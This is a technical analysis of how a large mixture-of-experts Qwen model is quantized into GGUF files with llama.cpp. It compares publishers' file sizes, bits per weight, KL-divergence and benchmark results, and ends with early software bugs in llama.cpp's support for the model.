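llama.cpp compresses a matrix row by row, and each row has to contain a whole number of blocks. The gate and up matrices of the experts have rows of 2,560 weights, or exactly ten blocks of 256. The down matrices have rows of 640, which is two and a half blocks, and the n-gram table has rows of 160, which is less than one. Both fit formats with blocks of 32.

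When a row doesn't fit, the quantizer switches to a format with smaller blocks. The replacements are in the llama.cpp source code:

| Requested format | Bits per weight | Replacement | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ1_S to IQ3_S | 1.6 to 3.4 | IQ4_NL | 4.5 |
| IQ4_XS | 4.25 | IQ4_NL | 4.5 |
| Q2_K and Q3_K | 2.6 and 3.4 | Q4_0 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 4.5 | Q5_0 | 5.5 |
| Q5_K | 5.5 | Q5_1 | 6.0 |
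| Q6_K | 6.6 | Q8_0 | 8.5 |

The program prints a warning for each affected tensor, and BatiAI mentions seeing one, so AtomicChat isn't quite right that this happens silently. But the file's label stays the same, so someone who only downloads the file gets no warning.

The down matrices contain 40.3 billion weights and the table contains 51.2 billion, and together they make up 52 percent of the file. At 4.5 bits per weight they take up 51.5 GB, no matter how much the publisher compresses the rest.

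The replacements make mid-sized files larger too. In Q4_K_M, half the down matrices should get Q6_K and end up with Q8_0, and the other half should get Q4_K and end up with Q5_0. They average seven bits per weight in what people call a four-bit file. The expected size is then:

- Gate and up matrices, 80.5 billion weights at 4.5 bits: 45.3 GB
- Down matrices, 40.3 billion weights at an average of 7 bits: 35.2 GB
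- N-gram table, 51.2 billion weights at 5.5 bits: 35.2 GB
- Everything else, about 5 billion weights at roughly 6 bits: 4 GB

The total of almost 120 GB matches bartowski's 119.6 GB file and works out to 5.4 bits per weight. llama.cpp's *quantize* guide lists 4.9 bits per weight for the same label on Llama 3.1 8B, whose rows fit. At 4.9 bits, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take up about 108 GB.

### The n-gram table has no importance statistics

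The importance matrix doesn't cover the n-gram table. The program copies rows out of the table and never multiplies the table by an activation, so there are no activations to record, no matter how much sample text the publisher uses. The quantizer has to treat errors in all 51.2 billion of the table's weights as equally important. AtomicChat calls this quantizing the table "blind".

Unsloth keeps the table at four bits or more per weight in all its files. It says that the program reads the table in a random pattern and that heavy compression would damage the model. The reading pattern affects how fast the computer can fetch rows, but it doesn't explain why rounding them would do more harm. Unsloth also had little choice, since the formats the quantizer substitutes for rows of 160 weights all use at least 4.5 bits per weight.

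The table seems to tolerate compression well down to about that level. AtomicChat made two otherwise identical versions with the table at 6 and 8.5 bits, and the difference in fidelity was no larger than the measurement error. qtum, another volunteer publisher, reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* that going from Q8_0 to Q4_0 "costs nothing", but gives no supporting figures. BatiAI checked Korean output, on the theory that damage tends to appear first in languages other than English, and found no stray Chinese or Japanese characters even with its smallest file. That is a fairly weak test, since a model can lose some knowledge and still write clean Korean. None of these results shows how well a two-bit table would work.

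Some of bartowski's files are a poor choice for this model because the quantizer treats the n-gram table as a kind of token embedding. Versions such as Q2_K_L and Q4_K_L store the embeddings and the output table at Q8_0, which adds little to the file size on most models. Here the n-gram table is also stored at Q8_0, so Q2_K_L takes up 107.2 GB, compared with 80.9 GB for Q2_K. The n-gram table accounts for about 25.6 GB of the difference. The nominally two-bit Q2_K_L is even larger than bartowski's 100.6 GB Q4_0 file, which stores the experts at far higher precision.

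### Why the "1-bit" file weighs 72.5 GB

Unsloth's smallest file, UD-IQ1_S, is more than three times the 22 GB that the model would take up at exactly one bit per weight. It is named after IQ1_S, a format that uses 1.56 bits per weight according to D-Central's *GGUF Quantization Quality*, but only some of the file's tensors use that format.

In the breakdown below, the sizes of the table (28.8 GB) and the parts that every token uses (3.9 GB) come from the user report on Qwen's Hugging Face page used in the previous section. The figure for the down matrices assumes that Unsloth used a 4.5-bit format for them. The gate and up matrices account for the rest.

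| Part | Weights | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 51.2 billion | 28.8 GB | 4.5 |
| Expert down matrices | 40.3 billion | 22.7 GB | 4.5 |
| Parts that every token uses | about 5 billion | 3.9 GB | about 6 to 7 |
| Expert gate and up matrices | 80.5 billion | 17.1 GB | 1.7 |
| Whole file | 177 billion | 72.5 GB | 3.3 |

The gate and up matrices take 1.7 bits per weight, which is between IQ1_S and the next format up, IQ1_M, at 1.75 bits. This is as expected if Unsloth used IQ1_S for most layers and more bits for some. So fewer than half of the weights are close to one bit.

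The uncompressed GGUF in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF* is 354.0 GB, which confirms the count of 177 billion weights. The model's full count of 180 billion parameters includes the drafting module, which isn't in the file, so dividing by that count would give too low an average, 3.2 bits.

"1-bit" files of other models also use more than one bit per weight, but they get closer to one than the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next file does. llama.cpp's guide lists 2.0 bits per weight for IQ1_S on Llama 3.1 8B, and Unsloth's UD-IQ1_S version of Qwen3.8-27B is 6.2 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight. Unsloth therefore reasonably describes the "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as less aggressive than its label suggests, although the experts' gate and up matrices, which make up most of the main model, are still extremely compressed.

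Because of the incompressible half, choosing the smallest quantization also saves little space. Bartowski's IQ1_S file is 70.1 GB, only a fifth smaller than the 88.0 GB IQ3_XXS file, but it stores the gate and up matrices with about half as many bits.

### AtomicChat's recipe

AtomicChat has published the most detailed account of how to compress this model, including the command it used. It computed the importance matrix from the BF16 weights, which took a little over three hours on four NVIDIA B200 cards. The router selected nearly every expert while processing the sample text, missing only six of the 512 experts in layer 0 and one in layer 47. AtomicChat writes that these gaps don't close "at any corpus size", but it describes only two sizes, 1,200 and 4,000 chunks, and the larger closed half of the gaps.

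AtomicChat then used the statistics to decide which layers should get more bits. Six of the seven layers with the highest activation totals were near the end (layers 40, 41, 42, 44, 45 and 46), and the seventh was layer 0. So the recipe uses IQ3_S for the gate and up matrices in layers 0 to 3 and 40 to 47, and the smaller IQ2_S in the other 36 layers. Using IQ3_S in those 12 layers adds about 2.2 GB. The first and last eighths of the model, which llama.cpp's rules favour, also contain 12 layers, but only six of them are at the end, compared with eight in this recipe.

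The evidence for this is suggestive at most. Layer 1 had only a quarter of layer 0's total, so the statistics don't obviously justify upgrading layers 1 to 3. Rounding errors also don't necessarily do the most harm in layers with large activations. According to llama.cpp's guide, statistics based on squared activations are less reliable than those based on raw values. AtomicChat has not published a direct test, which would compare two files of the same size with the extra bits in different layers.

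AtomicChat chose IQ4_NL for the down matrices over MXFP4, which uses a quarter of a bit less per weight and would have saved about 1.3 GB. The MXFP4 code in llama.cpp accepts the importance matrix but then discards it, so another 23 percent of the weights would have lost the benefit of the calibration.

The "4.27bpw" in the name of AtomicChat's recommended file is its average number of bits per weight. Each group of tensors contributes its share of the weights multiplied by its bits:

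| Group | Weights | Format | Bits per weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 51.2 billion | Q5_1 | 6.00 | 1.74 |
| Expert gate and up matrices | 80.5 billion | IQ2_S, with IQ3_S in 12 layers | 2.78 | 1.27 |
| Expert down matrices | 40.3 billion | IQ4_NL | 4.50 | 1.02 |
| Everything else | 5.0 billion | Q8_0 | 8.50 | 0.24 |
| Total | 177.0 billion | | | 4.27 |

AtomicChat's breakdown adds up to only 4.24. AtomicChat may have counted IQ2_S as 2.5 bits, the rounded figure that D-Central also gives, instead of the actual 2.56, which would explain most of the gap.

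AtomicChat also understates the file's size, listing 92.9 GB in total and 54.5 GB outside the table. At 4.27 bits per weight, these should be about 94.4 GB and 56 GB. Its 5-bit version, which it describes as identical except for the table, has 56.1 GB outside the table. That agrees with the calculation, so a user with 64 GB of memory should probably plan for 56 GB.

AtomicChat credits the recipe with cutting KL divergence, a measure of how far the output departs from the original model's, by 63 percent "at the same file size", but by its own figures the older file is 84.9 GB and the newer one 92.9 GB. The older file also seems to have used IQ1_M for the gate and up matrices, which would mean they went from about 1.75 to 2.78 bits per weight. That increase alone would have reduced the error a good deal, so it is impossible to tell how much the better formats and the choice of layers added.

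### How other publishers chose

vumpt's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* is a plain Q4_K_M file of about 120 GB that accepts all of llama.cpp's replacements. vumpt writes that the table fell back to Q5_0 from Q6_K, but under llama.cpp's rules Q6_K would have become Q8_0, so the quantizer must have started from Q4_K.

tarruda avoids the replacements by using IQ4_NL for both the main weights and the table. Its blocks of 32 fit every row. This costs very little space: bartowski's IQ4_NL file is only 2.6 GB larger than the IQ4_XS one.

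qtum compresses the table to Q4_0 in its two smallest files and spends the savings on the gate and up matrices. It also keeps Gated DeltaNet's tensors and the connections between layers in F32, a 32-bit format, because it expects heavy compression there to harm the model's recall of earlier text. Protecting them is reasonable, but F32 takes up twice as much space as the BF16 originals and can't add any precision. BF16 would have saved more than 2 GB.

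BatiAI's Q6_K file stores its table at Q5_1 because the usual replacement, Q8_0, would make the table 54.4 GB. llama.cpp can't split a single tensor across files, and BatiAI believed Hugging Face's 50 GB limit per file was absolute. It evidently isn't, because AtomicChat's 5-bit version on the same site has a 54.4 GB table. Given AtomicChat's test of the two precisions, BatiAI's users probably lost nothing from the lower precision.

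These choices make labels a poor guide to what a file contains. Since the table tolerates compression well, the bits per weight of the main model alone are more informative than the average for the whole file:

| File | Size | N-gram table | Average, whole file | Average, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ1_S | 72.5 GB | 28.8 GB | 3.3 bits | 2.8 bits |
| qtum IQ1_M-layered | 82.0 GB | 28.8 GB | 3.7 bits | 3.4 bits |
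| AtomicChat 4.27bpw-Q4_K_M | about 94 GB | 38.4 GB | 4.3 bits | 3.6 bits |
| bartowski IQ4_XS | 97.7 GB | 28.8 GB | 4.4 bits | 4.4 bits |
| qtum IQ4_XS | 127.6 GB | probably 54.4 GB | 5.8 bits | 4.7 bits |
| vumpt Q4_K_M | about 120 GB | 35.2 GB | 5.4 bits | 5.4 bits |

The two IQ4_XS files differ by 30 GB, almost all of it in the table and the F32 tensors. AtomicChat's file has "Q4_K_M" in its name, but none of its tensors use Q4_K. AtomicChat added the standard label closest to the file's average so that other software can recognise it. Most of the file's gate and up matrices use about 2.6 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 in an ordinary Q4_K_M file.

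## How far the compressed versions depart from the original

Publishers measure how much compression has changed a model's output by running the original and the compressed model on the same text and comparing the probabilities each gives to the next token. The change can't be judged from a file's label or size. Unsloth and AtomicChat have both made this comparison for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Few people have tested whether the compressed versions still solve the same problems, and most of them used four-bit files for NVIDIA hardware, which are too large for most people's home computers.

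### Three measures of the difference

llama.cpp includes a program for these comparisons, and huy-rocks' *Qwen3.6 27B quantization benchmark* (2026) shows how to use it on an older Qwen model. In the first run, the BF16 original reads a text and the program saves its predictions at every position. In the second run, the compressed model reads the same text and the program compares the two sets of predictions.

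The most informative result is the KL divergence, or KLD. If P(x) is the probability that the original gives to token x, and Q(x) is the compressed model's, then the divergence at one position is

KLD = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Publishers usually quote the mean over all positions. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, two positions might look like this:

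| Position | Original: "yes" / "no" | Compressed: "yes" / "no" | KLD | Same first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.0915 | Yes |
| B | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.0032 | No |

For position A, the calculation is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. As the example shows, a large change can leave it unaffected (A), while a trivial one can lower it (B). A disagreement like B hardly matters in practice. Under Qwen's recommended settings, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the original would often choose "no" there too.

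Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the actual text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The perplexity ratio divides the compressed model's perplexity by the original's, so a ratio of 1.03 means perplexity rose by 3 percent. Unsloth rejects this measure because errors can cancel out. If the probabilities at position A occur twice, and the text continues once with "yes" and once with "no", the original's perplexity is 2.50 and the compressed model's is 2.04, so the compressed model looks better despite the damage.

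None of the three measures captures how a compressed model's mistakes affect the rest of an answer it writes. During measurement, the model reads the real text at every position, even where it would have written something else.

### Unsloth's ten files

Unsloth published these results in its guide to the model. The final column, calculated from the others, shows the points of agreement gained per extra gigabyte over the next smaller file.

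| File | Size | Top-1 agreement | Mean KLD | KLD at the worst positions | Points gained per extra GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 72.5 GB | 77.3% | 0.396 | 7.21 | |
| UD-IQ1_M | 74.5 GB | 79.7% | 0.315 | 6.20 | 1.2 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 78.9 GB | 82.7% | 0.225 | 4.91 | 0.7 |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 82.0 GB | 85.4% | 0.165 | 4.04 | 0.9 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 90.0 GB | 88.3% | 0.107 | 3.05 | 0.4 |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 93.7 GB | 89.6% | 0.084 | 2.37 | 0.3 |
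| UD-Q4_K_XL | 111.3 GB | 92.3% | 0.047 | 1.55 | 0.15 |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 158.3 GB | 93.7% | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| UD-Q6_K_XL | 169.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Q8_0 | 188.2 GB | 94.1% | 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.002 |

The "worst positions" column is probably the 99.9th percentile, the KLD that one position in a thousand exceeds. llama.cpp prints this figure by default, as ubergarm's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-GGUF* shows for an older model. For that model, the 99.9th percentile was 17 times the mean and the maximum was more than 150 times. In Unsloth's table, the "worst positions" values are 18 to 33 times the mean.

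Extra gigabytes improve fidelity most among the smallest files. Going from 72.5 to 93.7 GB adds 12 points of agreement and cuts the mean KLD by almost 80 percent. The next 17.6 GB, up to UD-Q4_K_XL, add 2.7 points, and a further 77 GB add less than two. Someone with enough memory for UD-Q4_K_XL therefore has little reason to choose anything larger. For someone with less memory, the largest file that fits is generally the best choice.

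The mean KLD can be converted into a ratio of token probabilities. When a token is sampled from the original model, the compressed model gives that token, on average (geometric mean), e^(−KLD) times the original's probability. This ratio is 67 percent for UD-IQ1_S, 95 percent for UD-Q4_K_XL and 97 percent for Q8_0.

For code, the largest divergences may matter more than the mean, because one wrong token can break a program. If the worst-positions column is the 99.9th percentile, a 5,000-token answer from UD-IQ1_S would contain about five positions with a KLD above 7. At those positions, the compressed model assigns almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

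Unsloth's guide advertises 80 percent "top-1% accuracy" for the 1-bit version. This measures how often the compressed model's top choice for the next token matches the original's, not how often its answers are correct or how much of its benchmark scores it keeps. The figure is for UD-IQ1_M, the second-smallest file. The smallest, at 72.5 GB, reaches 77.3 percent.

### Why the 8-bit file agrees only 94 percent of the time

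Rounding to eight bits introduces very small errors, so 94 percent is surprisingly low. For Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller model without experts, AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* reports that the Q8_0 file agrees with the original at 98.9 percent of positions and has a mean KLD of 0.00064. Unsloth's KLD figure for Flash-Next is about 40 times as high. The two publishers used different tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

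The file sizes help narrow down the cause. Unsloth's three largest versions may store nearly everything at 8.5 bits per weight and differ only in the experts' gate and up matrices, which would have 5.5, 6.6 and 8.5 bits per weight. The files would then be 157.9, 168.6 and 188.1 GB, within 0.6 GB of their real sizes.

Each additional bit halves the typical rounding error. For small errors, the KLD caused by rounding is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it should fall to about a quarter. Going from five to six bits in the gate and up matrices lowers the total KLD by only 0.0033, from 0.0304 to 0.0271. At that rate, further bits would remove only about 0.001 more. Even with no rounding in those matrices, the KLD would still be about 0.026, so something else causes nearly all of the 8-bit file's divergence.

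One possible cause is the way the model selects experts. Each router uses only the 10 experts with the highest scores, and the tenth and eleventh may score almost the same. A tiny numerical difference can then swap one for the other, which changes the result much more than the difference would on its own. This can happen in any of 48 layers. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, the attention layers' choice of text blocks can change in the same way.

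The tiny differences may come from the arithmetic rather than the stored weights. When llama.cpp multiplies with compressed weights, it usually also rounds the inputs to eight bits, but it does not do this with BF16 weights. Using different hardware or adding the same numbers in a different order also changes the last digits of the result.

Expert selection can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older model that ubergarm tested, is also a mixture of experts, and one of its compressed versions had a mean KLD of only 0.0023 and 97.0 percent agreement. The new parts of Flash-Next's architecture may be unusually sensitive to compression, or llama.cpp, which had only recently added support for the model, may have handled the original and compressed files differently.

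Comparing two runs of the BF16 model under slightly different conditions would help to settle this, but Unsloth's table doesn't include such a comparison. FriendliAI's *Which of the four builds*, which covers versions of Qwen3.8-27B, includes controls of this type and puts the baseline difference between two serving programs at 0.0005.

Until someone runs that control, the best estimate of the floor in Unsloth's test is a KLD of about 0.026 and agreement of about 94 percent. By that estimate, UD-Q4_K_XL's agreement is about two points below the highest a compressed file could realistically get, and eight points below 100 percent. The test can't show whether Q8_0 is better than UD-Q6_K_XL.

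### AtomicChat's three files

AtomicChat compared its files with BF16 on 87 chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 356,000 tokens in total. It says the text was neutral and was not used to compute the importance matrix. With this many tokens, random variation should change the agreement scores by about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

| File | Size | Top-1 agreement | Mean KLD | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
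| 3.84bpw-IQ4_XS | 84.9 GB | 82.7% | 0.2277 | 1.102 |
| 4.27bpw-Q4_K_M | 92.9 GB | 89.5% | 0.0842 | 1.026 |
| 5.00bpw-Q5_K_M | 110.5 GB | 89.6% | 0.0837 | 1.026 |

The last two files differ only in the precision of the n-gram table, so the extra 17.6 GB buys essentially nothing.

Perplexity rose by 2.6 percent, less than the 8.8 percent rise that a mean KLD of 0.0842 would produce if the test text had come from the original model itself. Much of the change in the probabilities therefore did little harm to the model's predictions of this text.

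AtomicChat credits its recipe with the 63 percent drop in KLD from the first file to the second, but the second is also 8 GB larger. Unsloth's table can be used to estimate how much of the drop comes from size. Interpolation between Unsloth's files gives a KLD of about 0.14 at 84.9 GB and 0.09 at 92.9 GB, a 37 percent reduction. If size had the same effect on AtomicChat's files, the older recipe would have reached about 0.14 at the new size, and the better recipe would account for a further 41 percent reduction, which is still substantial. This estimate is only approximate because it applies one publisher's curve to another's files.

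### Why the publishers' figures are not comparable

AtomicChat's and Unsloth's KLD figures can't be compared directly, because KLD depends on the test as well as the file, and their tests differ. AtomicChat describes its test text, the text's length and the reference, while Unsloth's guide gives none of these details for this model. The results are close, with a KLD of 0.0842 for AtomicChat's 92.9 GB file and 0.0836 for Unsloth's 93.7 GB file, and agreement within a tenth of a point, but they don't establish that the two files are equally faithful to the original.

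The choice of test text alone can change the KLD a great deal. According to FriendliAI, Qwen's official FP8 version of Qwen3.8-27B has a KLD of 0.0053 on one set of texts and 0.0128 on another. This 2.4-fold difference is bigger than the difference in KLD between Unsloth's 82.0 and 93.7 GB files.

Testers also measure the divergence differently. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026) uses a short and a long test mode and warns that their means are not directly comparable. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench uses only the 40 most likely tokens and estimates a value for any token missing from one model's list. Either method is reasonable if the tester uses it for every file.

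The volunteer publisher qtum measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and got results that look far worse:

| File | Size | Perplexity | Ratio to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | 354.0 GB | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| IQ4_XS | 127.6 GB | 1.84 | 1.07 |
| IQ3_XXS | 115.3 GB | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| IQ2_XS-layered | 89.7 GB | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| IQ1_M-layered | 82.0 GB | 4.41 | 2.57 |

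qtum's smallest file more than doubles the perplexity, while AtomicChat's file of nearly the same size raises it by 10 percent. qtum's recipe may well be worse, but its test is also unusual. The original model has a perplexity of 1.72 on the test articles, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 58 percent, compared with 25 percent on AtomicChat's text. The model has probably memorised parts of the articles, which have been in wide use for years. Heavy compression may destroy memorised wording well before it damages general abilities as much. The sample is also small, at 12 chunks of 512 tokens, about a sixtieth of AtomicChat's. qtum warns readers not to compare its figures with anyone else's.

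Unsloth and AtomicChat both have an interest in the outcome, since each publishes the files it tests and offers an application for running them. For Qwen3.8-27B, each finds that its own files are generally the best. Unsloth advertises more than 10 percent better top-1 accuracy than every other provider at the same size. AtomicChat downloaded rival files, measured them all against the same reference, and came out slightly ahead of Unsloth at most sizes:

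| Size | AtomicChat's KLD | Unsloth's KLD |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 and 11.9 GB | 0.0697 | 0.0733 |
| 17.1 and 17.9 GB | 0.0113 | 0.0096 |
| 20.2 GB | 0.0042 | 0.0044 |
| 25.0 and 25.9 GB | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

These gaps are small, and AtomicChat acknowledges that Unsloth's 17.9 GB file is better than its own 17.1 GB file. AtomicChat may have tested Unsloth's files before their final update. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with a general 10 percent lead for Unsloth.

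A publisher's choice of test text can unintentionally favour its own files. Unsloth points out that files calibrated on Wikipedia do better in tests that also use Wikipedia. AtomicChat keeps its test and calibration texts separate but takes both from the same collection, so its test may favour its own files.

AtomicChat says it also re-measured other publishers' files for Flash-Next, but its table includes only its own three. So no published table yet ranks the two companies' files for this model on the same text.

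### Short runs of text

A token-by-token comparison reveals little about longer answers, as Unsloth stresses. In its Divergence-300 test, Unsloth had the original and compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B continue 300 prompts, always taking the most likely token, and compared the first 32 tokens. The prompts came from coding, command-line and mathematics benchmarks, long documents, and text in non-Latin scripts.

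A file with 77 percent top-1 agreement scored about 8 percent on this test, which apparently requires the whole run to match. More than nine out of ten answers had therefore diverged within a sentence or two. If every token had an independent 77 percent chance of matching, only about one run in 4,300 would match. The real score is much higher because disagreements cluster where the original model has no strongly favored next token, and other stretches of text are easy to predict.

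An answer that differs from the original model's can be just as good, since there are many ways to write a working program. But Unsloth found that the most compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B repeated themselves, returned empty answers and could not call tools reliably. It advises against using the 1-bit versions as agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools).

The smallest Flash-Next file also has 77 percent agreement, but the same warning doesn't necessarily apply. Its main model averages 2.8 bits per weight, compared with about 1.8 for the 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B. If Flash-Next can reach at most 94 percent agreement in Unsloth's test, then 77 percent means less damage than it would for a model whose 8-bit file reaches 99, though only tests on real tasks can show how much less.

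### Benchmarks at four bits

NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026) reports the broadest of these tests, comparing Qwen's eight-bit FP8 version with a four-bit version about 63 percent smaller than the original. NVIDIA compressed only the experts to four bits, kept the n-gram table at eight bits, and left attention and most other parts in BF16. Both versions ran at the highest reasoning setting, with up to 131,072 tokens per answer.

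| Benchmark | FP8 | Four-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.0 | 91.5 | −0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 34.7 | 35.4 | +0.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 90.8 | 90.1 | −0.7 |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 77.1 | 78.3 | +1.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 16.3 | 18.8 | +2.5 |
| AA-LCR (finding facts in long texts) | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.2 |
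| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.5 | 81.0 | +0.5 |
| Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 28.1 | 27.6 | −0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 83.3 | 82.9 | −0.4 |

The four-bit version scores higher than the original on five benchmarks and lower on four, and its average is half a point higher. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model, so the gains of two points or more are probably random variation, which could also hide a real loss of about a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, each score is based on 2,158 questions and has a standard error of about one point.

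The table uses FP8 as its baseline, so it does not show any loss between BF16 and FP8. That loss is probably small. SemiAnalysis quotes Qwen calling the FP8 version's results "nearly identical" to the original's, and on the three benchmarks that both NVIDIA and Qwen list, NVIDIA's FP8 scores are within about a point of Qwen's scores for the original.

Benchmark averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a paper Unsloth cites, found that compression makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so the total may stay the same although the model has changed. The paper also found that these "flips" correlate closely with KL divergence (KLD), which is a good reason to measure KLD even though users care about tasks.

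In a smaller test, mbehr90's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-nvfp4* compared the FP8 and four-bit versions directly with BF16, using the same 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. BF16 got 95.0 percent right, FP8 96.5 and the four-bit version 96.0. The differences from BF16 amount to two or three questions, well within the margin of error. The four-bit version's answers were also slightly shorter on average.

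GSM8K is too easy to reveal moderate damage to a model this strong. The same problem affects the evaluation of a version derived from RadixArk's files, which compresses the attention layers further. Its card lists unchanged scores of 97.27 percent on GSM8K and 100 percent on AIME26, a mathematics competition. The AIME26 score uses the most common answer from eight attempts, so several attempts could be wrong without changing it.

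primitive-ai's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* covers a wider range of questions, with 1,170 knowledge and reasoning items and 200 tool-calling items. Its four-bit version scored 92.2 percent on knowledge and reasoning. On tool calling, it scored 84.6 percent when a call was required, but only 56.7 percent when the right response was to call nothing. Primitive could not run the uncompressed model on its single graphics card, so the results don't show how much of this weakness comes from compression. A compressed Qwen3.8-27B of about 22 GB scored 90.4, 85.5 and 54.5 percent on the same items. On this test at least, Flash-Next offers only a small advantage over a model that needs far less storage.

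Primitive also varied the precision of the n-gram table while leaving the experts unchanged. The knowledge score was 92.2 percent with the table in BF16, 92.2 percent in FP8 and 92.9 percent in a four-bit format, and the tool-calling scores stayed within their usual variation. AtomicChat and qtum had concluded from token probabilities that the table tolerates compression well, and Primitive's results on actual questions support that conclusion.

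Measuring the weights is a poor substitute for any of these tests. dabsLabs' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next — NVFP4* reports that its four-bit experts differ from the originals by about 8.7 percent, and compares the result to a high-quality JPEG that is "nearly indistinguishable" from the original. dabsLabs had not yet run the finished model when it made this comparison. NVIDIA's results make the comparison plausible for four-bit experts in general, but they don't show that it holds for this file.

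NVIDIA's results also don't verify AtomicChat's statement that files from Q4_K_M upwards are "within a point or two of full precision" on benchmarks. AtomicChat gives no test to support it. Its recommended "Q4_K_M" file stores most of the expert weights at well under four bits, so NVIDIA's results are weak evidence of that file's accuracy.

### Benchmarks at lower precision

There is much less evidence about versions below four bits. sdworld's *Qwen3.8-Next SDnvfp2* compares a version with two-bit experts, which takes up about 100 GB, with another developer's four-bit version. On 300 GSM8K questions, the two-bit version got 97.0 percent right and the four-bit version 99.3 percent. The difference, nine errors against two, suggests a real loss but could be chance. On a tool-use test with 88 scenarios, the two-bit version scored 148 out of 176 points and the four-bit version 146. The two versions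 ran on different serving software, which may also have affected the results.

Unsloth has tested a 1-bit GGUF file on much harder tasks. In November 2026, it reported that the file scored 54.0 percent on DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark in which the model works as a programming agent, and 68.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both results are for version 3.1 of Unsloth's compression method, so they don't apply to the earlier file with 77.3 percent agreement.

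Unsloth's text gives no matching scores for the original, but other publishers' results provide a rough comparison:

| Benchmark | Unsloth, 1-bit | Higher-precision version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0 | 58.7 (Qwen, original) | −4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 68.3 | 83.3 (NVIDIA, FP8) | −15.0 |

Qwen ran DeepSWE with two agent programs and reported the better result, according to the notes in Unsloth's copy of the model card. Unsloth doesn't describe its own setup, and the agent program, time limits and number of attempts can all change such scores by several points. The size of the loss is therefore very uncertain, though a 15-point gap is probably too large to come from differences in setup alone.

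Even with a loss of this size, the 1-bit version would remain a capable agent. Its DeepSWE score is well above the 42.2 percent that Qwen lists for the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B, so it is implausible that the 1-bit Flash-Next breaks down on agent tasks as the 1-bit Qwen3.8-27B did. An independent test of the original and compressed files in the same setup would be much stronger evidence.

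## Software support and the faults users had to work around

A model file contains weights and settings but no code for combining them, so each program has to implement a new architecture before it can run the model. The llama.cpp maintainers merged support in pull request 27742 the day after the release. Early users then ran into a series of faults. Most have simple fixes, but several slowed the model or made its answers worse without any error message.

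### What llama.cpp had to add

Every GGUF file includes the name of its model's architecture, in this case "qwen4exp", and a program that doesn't recognise the name can't load the file. Before llama.cpp merged support for the architecture, users had to download the unfinished code and compile it themselves, as an early Japanese version of Unsloth's guide instructed. The guide describes the pull request as Unsloth's own, so llama.cpp probably benefited from Unsloth's early access to the model.

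llama.cpp could already run Gated DeltaNet layers, which earlier Qwen models use. Most of the rest was new:

- **Conversion.** Qwen's original files split the n-gram table into 128 pieces, according to BatiAI, and the GGUF file stores it as a single tensor. The publisher of *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF* needed a further fix on top of the pull request to convert the model at all.
- **Quantization.** vumpt credits the pull request with making the quantizer substitute other formats for rows that don't fit. One gap remained for BatiAI: its importance matrix didn't cover the small matrices that connect the four streams, and the lowest-precision formats refuse to work without one. BatiAI could make its IQ3_XXS file only after assigning those matrices to IQ4_NL.
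- **Computation.** The program needed code for the table lookup, the four streams and QSA, including a separate cache for the indexer's keys.

The table lookup and QSA both depend on earlier tokens, and the subtlest early bugs were in how llama.cpp stored those tokens. QSA ranks tokens using the indexer's cache and then reads them from the KV cache, so each token must be in the same slot in both caches. In an early version, the slots could differ, and the layer then read the wrong tokens. llama.cpp now assigns the slots for both caches together.

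The lookup needs the two preceding tokens. The early code stored them with the loaded model, which all sessions share, and labelled them only with a conversation number. Two sessions that used the same number overwrote each other's tokens. A check caught the mismatch and replaced the missing tokens with end-of-text markers, so the program kept running but fetched the wrong rows. The answers got worse "silently", as llama.cpp's developers put it. Saved conversations had a similar problem, because the save file left out the two tokens. The developers fixed both bugs by moving the tokens into each session's memory and saving them with it. They describe the new save format as part of an unreleased series, so the bugs probably affected mainly people who compiled development versions.

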